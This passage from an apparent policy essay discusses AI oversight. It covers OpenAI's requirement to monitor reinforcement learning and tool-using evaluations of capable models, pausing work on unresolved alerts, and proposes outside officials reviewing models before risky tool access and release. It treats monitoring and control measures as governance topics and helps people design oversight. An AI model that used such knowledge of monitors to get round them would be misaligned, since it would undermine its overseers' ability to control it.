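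Some of OpenAI's rules already work this way. Its framework requires staff to identify the ways severe harm could happen in a particular deployment, match safeguards to each one, measure how well the safeguards work and assess the remaining risk. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has required monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The requirement depends on both the model's capability and its access to tools. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

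MIL-STD-882E has two serious weaknesses as a guide to frontier AI. It defines a mishap as unintentional harm, so it doesn't naturally cover a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen. It also relies on engineers to think of the hazards, which is much harder for a model with millions of users than for a chemical plant.

A combined system could send a model to named officials outside the company if it reached a capability threshold or if that couldn't be ruled out. The officials would review the model before it received risky tools and again before release. Hazard analysis would then set the safeguards and testing for each use, including deliberate misuse. A new use would go back to the officials only if it fell outside their approval or got a stricter rating, so they wouldn't have to review every update.

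Such a system would need a law, because the Pentagon can refuse to field its own weapons but has no similar control over a private company's products. The officials would also need enough expertise to question the developer's tests. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone also applies to countries, since a slow review in one country could leave its security teams waiting while a less careful developer abroad releases a similar model.
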